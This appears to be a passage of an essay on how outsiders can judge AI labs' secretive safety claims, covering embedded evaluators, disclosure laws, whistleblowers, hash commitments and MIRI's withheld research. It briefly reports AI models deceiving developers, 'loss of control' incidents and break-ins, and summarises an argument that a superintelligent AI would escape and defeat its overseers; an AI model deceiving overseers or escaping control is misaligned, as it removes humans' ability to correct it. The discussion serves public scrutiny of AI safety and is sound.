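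Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) concludes that OpenAI has broken its promise of employee-like access. The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI, but Transluce also writes that its access is not "employee-like". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge but is still glad that credible outsiders are getting any access. That seems right to me for a first pilot, provided the next one goes further.

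The companies also choose their evaluators and sometimes pay them. METR took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation, and Transluce takes only computing costs and equipment for its pilot. Anthropic pays Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators had published a letter opposing such ties. Goodfire will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

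### What the law makes companies disclose

A law can require a company to accept checks that it could withdraw from if they were voluntary. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission has had the power since August 2026 to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, test the models itself or appoint experts to do so, and impose fines. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential, so most of what they learn isn't published. The public gets a summary of the material each company used for training. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also agreed to publish summaries of their safety documents where necessary to deal with serious risks.

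California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarizes their risk assessments and explains what part outside evaluators played. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

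Developers report serious incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days, and the public sees only anonymized yearly summaries. Unless it causes a catastrophe, a break-in that injures nobody counts as an incident only if the model deceived its own developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Many of the incidents companies disclosed in 2026 might not qualify.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish safety frameworks and gives them 72 hours to report incidents to the state. Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits from 2028. This fills a gap in SB 53, which makes developers describe their use of outside evaluators but does not require them to hire any. The public benefit will depend on how much of the auditors' findings people can read.

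The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Its signatories agreed to partner with an independent auditor or evaluator, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented its November programme as part of that commitment. How much the public can read still depends on each evaluator's contract. ITPro also reports that California sued OpenAI that month. The state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI can contest this in court, but a lawsuit can bring out facts that a company would leave out of its reports.

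### Staff who speak out

Evaluators and regulators mostly see what a company gives them, while its employees may know what is missing. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticize the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Signers were also forbidden to disclose that the agreements existed. After the report, Altman said he was embarrassed, and OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the terms.

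SB 53 protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. This is a sensible compromise for hazardous information, because an official can look into a complaint without publishing it. But the law does not include journalists or third-party evaluators among the people to whom employees can make protected reports.

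That omission matters because in October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators will learn less from them, whatever their contracts allow.

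### Publishing later

An organization can also wait to publish its work until the danger has passed, and publish a cryptographic fingerprint in the meantime to prove that the work exists. A hash function computes the fingerprint by turning the text into a short string of characters. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown text from its fingerprint, or to write two texts with the same one. Someone could guess a short text and test the guess, so the author adds a long random string before computing the fingerprint.

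Suppose an institute finishes a proof on 1 March 2027, prints its cryptographic fingerprint in a newspaper that day, and releases the proof in 2032. Anyone can then compute the released file's fingerprint and check it against the printed one. A match shows that the institute had exactly this text in 2027, but the proof could still contain errors.

An institute could also use this method to mislead readers by publishing eight fingerprints, one for each combination of answers to three yes-or-no questions, and later revealing only the forecast that came true. Readers can guard against this by counting the fingerprints and asking for all eight files, but they can do nothing if the institute never reveals any.

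A report from Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, shows the benefits and limits of late publication. Physicists on the wartime bomb project had worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air and burn the whole atmosphere. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller examined this risk in the secret report in August 1946, a year after the first test. They compared the energy the reaction would release with the energy it would lose as radiation, and found that the losses were always greater. They still wanted more work done because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

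The government later declassified the report, so anyone can now check its reasoning, but the people who would have died if it had been wrong could not check it before the tests. The physicists were right about the atmosphere, but the same laboratory got another secret calculation badly wrong. In 1954 its scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

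### What MIRI could have done

Most of the laws and embedded evaluators would not have helped check MIRI's secret programme, because MIRI had no powerful model to inspect. Some of the cheaper methods would have suited it well.

MIRI could have asked two outsiders to read its research once a year and publish a page on whether the research was making progress and whether the secrecy seemed justified. A funder such as Open Philanthropy could have chosen the reviewers to limit MIRI's influence over the result. The extra risk of a leak would have been small. On Conjecture's assumption that each person has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, adding two reviewers to a staff of 30 lowers the chance that nobody leaks from 74% to about 72%. Finding qualified reviewers would have been hard, as Open Philanthropy learned in 2016, and each might have needed weeks to understand the work.

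Publishing fingerprints would have taken MIRI almost no effort. After it stopped registering predictions publicly, it could have written down its milestones and estimated chances of success each year, published only the files' fingerprints, and released the files after the programme failed in 2020. Checking a fingerprint requires the whole text, so MIRI would have had to keep the milestones in a separate file from the technical ideas. Readers could then have tested Sabien's claim that MIRI's predictions about its projects were well calibrated.

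MIRI could also have invited an outside researcher to examine the code and notes after the failure, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. A week might have been enough to tell whether MIRI had built its experiments badly, one of the three explanations Soares could not choose between. If MIRI has kept the code, it could still do this.

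## How much secrecy should count against a source

Most people who hear a warning about AI, or a reassurance, can't follow the technical argument behind it. They have to judge the person making it instead. Hardwig thought that such trust is necessarily blind. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought a novice could sometimes do better, even when two apparent experts contradict each other. He listed five kinds of evidence the novice might use:

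- Arguments: what each expert says for their own view and against the other's.
- Agreement: how many other experts take each side.
- Appraisals: what other experts think of the two, including the degrees and credentials they have given them.
- Interests: whether either expert has something to gain from being believed.
- Track record: how often each has been right before.

Secrecy does the least harm to evidence about an expert's credentials and interests, since a novice can look these up without seeing the expert's work. Interests also matter more when the work is secret. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have backed better drugs, read their results generously, or left bad results unpublished. Readers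 have some hope of telling which if they can see the data.

Outsiders can still judge a secretive expert by their arguments, but only if the expert makes those arguments in public. A novice may not know whether a technical statement is true, but can see that one expert answers every objection while another answers none. Goldman treats this as an inconclusive sign of greater expertise, and warns that a well-coached speaker can fake some of it.

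Agreement among experts is harder to weigh. Suppose a reader gives a claim even odds, and an expert would endorse it with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.4 if it were false. The expert's endorsement raises the reader's estimate to 0.67. Endorsement by a second expert who is equally reliable and judges independently raises it to 0.80. But if the second endorsement comes from a colleague who would agree with the first expert nine times in ten, whether or not the claim is true, the estimate stays at 0.67, and ten more such colleagues would not change it. Goldman's example of this kind of agreement is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes.

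A second expert can add some evidence without starting from scratch, by hearing the first expert's reasons, looking for objections and finding that the objections fail. The 200 Anthropic employees who read the unredacted Risk Reports may be doing this, and so may MIRI's staff when they discuss secret work with each other, but outsiders can't see how hard they look for objections. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models, comparing academics' wariness of the field to suspicion of a person recruiting for a religion. That suspicion doesn't prove that anyone is merely following a leader, but secrecy leaves researchers with fewer ways to show that they aren't.

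Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Few people today can say whether an eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there that day will know. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must have some expertise, even if nobody else understands it. This works only if the predictions are public beforehand, so secrecy greatly weakens this kind of evidence. A prediction that AI will kill everyone is also useless as a test, since nobody would be alive to use the result if it came true. Readers have to rely on smaller predictions, and MIRI stopped registering predictions about its own research after 2018.

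### Good and bad reasons for refusing to share

Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more hopeful about lay people than Goldman is. She thinks anyone with a high school education and access to the web can judge a scientist's expertise, honesty and "epistemic responsibility", her term for a willingness to answer to other inquirers.

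She ranks expertise in eight steps, from lay people up to leaders of the field. The upper steps depend on publishing in peer-reviewed journals and on having other experts build on the findings, so a secretive researcher will rank lower than their knowledge deserves. Her signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest, faked data and misleading selection of evidence. Secrecy hides misleading selection, but outsiders can still see conflicts of interest.

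Secrecy matters most for a source's epistemic responsibility. Anderson lists four ways of evading peer review: refusing to share data "for no good reason", describing methods too vaguely for others to repeat the work, not submitting the work to journals, and going to the press or politicians before making the case to experts. Anthropic came close to the last in 2023, when it warned senators about biological weapons based on findings it kept private.

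Another sign of irresponsibility is repeating a claim that others have publicly refuted, without responding to them. In Anderson's example, someone who denies evolution says that there are no transitional fossils. A paleontologist lists a series of them leading to modern whales, and the denier repeats the claim. If the denier had answered that two of the animals were reptiles, that would have been false, but it would have been a reply. A lay reader can see the difference without knowing any biology, and can apply the same check to a secretive organization's public arguments.

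Anderson calls people arrogant when they expect others to believe them on their say-so but refuse to justify themselves, because they claim an authority they have not earned. She also faults many climate skeptics for talking to the press while their papers failed peer review or never reached it. A strict reader could condemn MIRI and every AI company on these grounds, but Anderson was writing about climate science, where hardly anything is dangerous to publish. She excuses secrecy for good reasons only when it concerns data, and she does not say which reasons are good.

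LSE's *Data secrecy* (2015) takes the strict view that a researcher whose data are not documented and readily available has committed misconduct, broadly defined. Pearce, Hartley and Nerlich (2016), in *Reviewing the evidence on transparency in science*, respond to a warning by the psychologists Stephan Lewandowsky and Dorothy Bishop that critics can turn data sharing and online debate against scientists. If that happens often, a researcher may have a decent reason to be wary of openness even when the work is harmless.

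The statistician Andrew Gelman (2016), in *Will transparency damage science*, cares less about peer review than about whether researchers say what they did. He did not object to publicity for unreviewed work in general, but he did object to it for a genetic study of 47 subjects, because no document described what its researchers had done. A later post on the same blog, *The authors of research papers have no obligation to share their data* (2023), adds in its full title that he has no obligation to believe them either. One reader of the post wrote that politicians who accept such results condone the secrecy, while another feared giving politicians an excuse to ignore science altogether. The rule is still useful for AI risk, because an organization may have every right to keep something secret, but others are not obliged to believe what it says about it.

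The philosopher David Thorstad makes a different complaint about effective altruism, the movement that has funded much of the research on AI risk. *Epistemics*, a post on his blog Reflective Altruism, contrasts academic work, which independent experts can reject, with the blog posts, podcasts and foundation reports in which effective altruists often present theirs. He objects to a lack of vetting, which is possible even with complete openness. A group could satisfy him by letting independent experts reject its work in confidence, and Gelman by posting everything online without any review. As far as outsiders can tell, MIRI's secret programme did neither.

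Thorstad has also asked how people would respond if the reviews they commissioned were negative. After reviewers in 2016 were mostly unimpressed, Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI money, but much less than it had considered.

The 2017 grant was harder to check. In *How effective and efficient is the funding policy of Open Philanthropy*, a philosopher of science describes asking Open Philanthropy what the $3.75 million was based on. It answered that it had relied largely on one expert's reasoning and did not have permission to share the reasoning or the expert's name. The philosopher also asked MIRI whether its list of publications was up to date, and got no reply. Journals also keep their reviewers anonymous and rarely publish their reports, but they usually consult more than one reviewer, and the philosopher wanted a panel. Outsiders could not check this reviewer's independence or interests,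 so by Goldman's standards the review was worth less to them than to Open Philanthropy.

### Four questions to ask

A lay reader can turn these criteria into four questions about any particular claim:

- Does the claim depend on the withheld material? If it doesn't, the reader can judge the public argument.
- Does the stated reason fit what the source is withholding? Danger is a reason to withhold a method, but hardly ever a reason to withhold a date or a budget.
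- Could the source have let in a qualified outsider? If so, danger to the public does not explain why nobody independent has looked.
- Has the source reported its failures? A source that does this voluntarily is less likely to be hiding worse ones.

The answers affect how far a reader should discount the claim. Suppose the public argument alone justifies a probability of 0.4, and the private evidence would raise it to 0.7 if it is as good as the source claims. A reader who is 90% sure that it is should settle on 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.67. One who is only 30% sure should settle on 0.49. A reader who ignores the private evidence is left with 0.4, so distrust lowers the estimate by at most the 0.3 that the evidence would have added. The estimate should fall below 0.4 only if the reader suspects that the source is hiding evidence against its own claim, which is the main reason to care whether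 it reports failures.

### MIRI's danger claim and its research claim

Yudkowsky and Soares restated MIRI's case that AI is dangerous in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow AI systems through training rather than designing their inner workings. Training a system to behave well does not reliably give it the goals its developers want, just as evolution gave people a taste for sugar that led them to invent calorie-free sweeteners. A system much more intelligent than people would pursue its own strange goals and defeat anyone who tried to stop it. Developers could not learn from this mistake as they usually do, because nobody would survive it.

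The argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does not depend on MIRI's secret research. Some critics reply that developers will get many chances to learn from weaker systems before they build a dangerous one. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that lessons from a system too weak to escape may not hold for one that can. Readers can weigh these arguments themselves, so secrecy should hardly affect how they judge the book. It matters a little for readers who are persuaded partly by Yudkowsky's two decades in the field, because they cannot assess some of what MIRI did in that time.

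MIRI's claim that its new research was promising depended entirely on what it withheld. Some of its reasons for secrecy applied to the technical ideas, but none applied to a list of dates and milestones. It could also have shown the research to an outsider, as it had done with logical induction before publication. Readers who did not already trust Soares had almost no reason to believe the claim at the time. But MIRI reported in 2020 that the research had failed, which should make them somewhat more willing to trust what it says about itself now.

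A claim could also fall between these two. MIRI could argue that alignment must be very hard because its own researchers worked on it for years and failed, while declining to show what they tried. Its public case would then depend partly on secret work.

MIRI mostly doesn't argue this way. On its website and in its strategy updates, it uses the failure to help explain why it turned from research to campaigning. The book relies on general features of AI training and on comparisons with other fields, such as nuclear power and space probes, where engineers found mistakes hard to correct. But a reader who sees that MIRI tried, failed and then became more alarmed could easily take the failure as evidence.

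The failure of MIRI's approach would be weak evidence that alignment is very hard. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that alignment is very hard and that it is manageable. If the approach was a long shot, with a 10% chance of working in the manageable case and 1% in the hard one, its failure raises the probability that alignment is very hard only from 0.50 to 0.52. If it had a 60% chance in the manageable case and still 1% in the hard one, the failure raises that probability to 0.71. MIRI can't claim both that the project was a long shot, as Sabien suggested when he defended it to donors, and that its failure is strong evidence about the problem. The possibility that MIRI carried out the work badly, which Soares raised, weakens the evidence further. A description of the obstacle that stopped the researchers would be much more useful, since others could check whether it also affects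 their own approaches.

### Companies and skeptics

The table applies the same questions to the AI companies and the skeptics. The last column is a judgment about secrecy only, so a claim with no discount may still be wrong.

| Source and claim | Does it depend on withheld material? | Does the reason fit? | Have outsiders looked? | Has it reported failures? | Discount for secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
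| MIRI: superhuman AI would be catastrophic | No | Not needed | Anyone can | Not needed | Almost none |
| MIRI: its secret research was promising | Entirely | Partly | No public sign of it | Yes, in outline | Heavy |
| Anthropic: the catastrophic risk from its models is low | Largely | Mostly | METR, for some parts | Yes, some after months | Moderate |
| OpenAI: its safeguards are adequate | Largely | Partly | Yes, with limits on what they publish | Yes, some after long delays | Moderate to heavy |
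| Google DeepMind: its models could not yet scheme | Partly | Unclear | Yes, they reviewed its published argument | No count of blocked papers | Moderate |
| Safe Superintelligence: it can build superintelligence safely | Entirely | Impossible to tell | No public sign of it | Nothing published | Almost total |
| Meta: the risk left after its safeguards is "moderate or lower" | Largely | Partly | Yes, Apollo Research tested one model | Confirmed a break-in once it was in the press | Moderate to heavy |
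| Academic skeptics: catastrophe is remote or overstated | Hardly | Not needed | Anyone can | Their arguments are public | Almost none |
| LeCun: language models won't reach human-level intelligence | No | Not needed | Anyone can | A failed prediction is on record | Almost none |
| Andreessen, Ng and Huang: people can control AI | Hardly | They give none | Anyone can read their arguments | Little public record | Small |

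Meta and Anthropic have similar answers to the first three questions. Anthropic ranks higher because it announced its break-ins without waiting for a press report. Evidence that Meta had already drafted its own announcement would be a reason to rank Meta higher.

Safe Superintelligence does worst, but it asks the public for very little. Its investors most need the evidence it withholds, and they may have seen some of it. If it began asking governments to rely on its safety work, its secrecy would matter much more.

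The test is of limited use for Andreessen and Huang because they hardly appeal to secret evidence. Goldman's question about interests is more relevant to them, since both stand to profit from AI. It is less relevant to the academics, though those who have sold books defending a view may also find it hard to give up. The academics' claim that ordinary safety controls work relies partly on companies' incident reports, so part of the discount on those reports applies to that claim too.

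Anderson advises lay people to suspend judgment until trustworthy experts agree, and they don't yet agree on how large the danger from AI is. The advice is reasonable for deciding what to believe, but governments have to act in the meantime, and how much evidence they need depends partly on how burdensome a precaution is.

### Was MIRI's secrecy responsible?

The best argument for MIRI is that a group can't undo publication, so if it doesn't know whether an idea is dangerous, it should keep it secret until it knows more. MIRI announced its rule in advance, listed the drawbacks, and reported the failure when few outsiders could have found out about it. Its donors knew they were paying for work they might never see. It didn't ask for laws on the strength of secret results, and the secret research was not part of any product. Anderson's charge of arrogance hardly applies, because MIRI asked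 very few people to take the research on trust.

But the freedom to publish later matters only if someone eventually uses it, and MIRI has given no public sign of doing so for the secret programme. The argument for secrecy also covers only the ideas, not the list of projects and costs that a donor asked for in 2025. The few people who did have to take the research on trust included engineers deciding whether to spend years working on it.

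The best argument against MIRI is that it gave up nearly all the checks at once, even those that would have been easy to keep. It named nobody who would decide what to release, stopped registering its predictions, and announced no outside reviewer. When the project failed, MIRI published no account from which other researchers could learn what to avoid. Yudkowsky and Soares liken today's AI engineers to alchemists, who were hopeful and ignorant of how their materials worked. Since they think researchers in this field deceive themselves so easily, they had a special reason to let someone else check their own research.

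MIRI's defenders can answer that such checks might have achieved little. Qualified reviewers were scarce, and MIRI gave up on the project fairly quickly. The failed project used up donors' money and staff time but injured nobody. Plenty of university projects also end without a published account. These points are fair for the years when the research was under way, but they don't explain the silence since 2020. By then MIRI no longer needed to protect its researchers' time for the project, and it had already admitted the embarrassing part.

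On this evidence, the 2018 decision to withhold technical ideas was defensible, though MIRI should have brought in a confidential reviewer. Its failure to publish even a short history of the project afterwards was a lapse, but a small one compared with OpenAI's delay in telling the Australian government about the Medicare portal.
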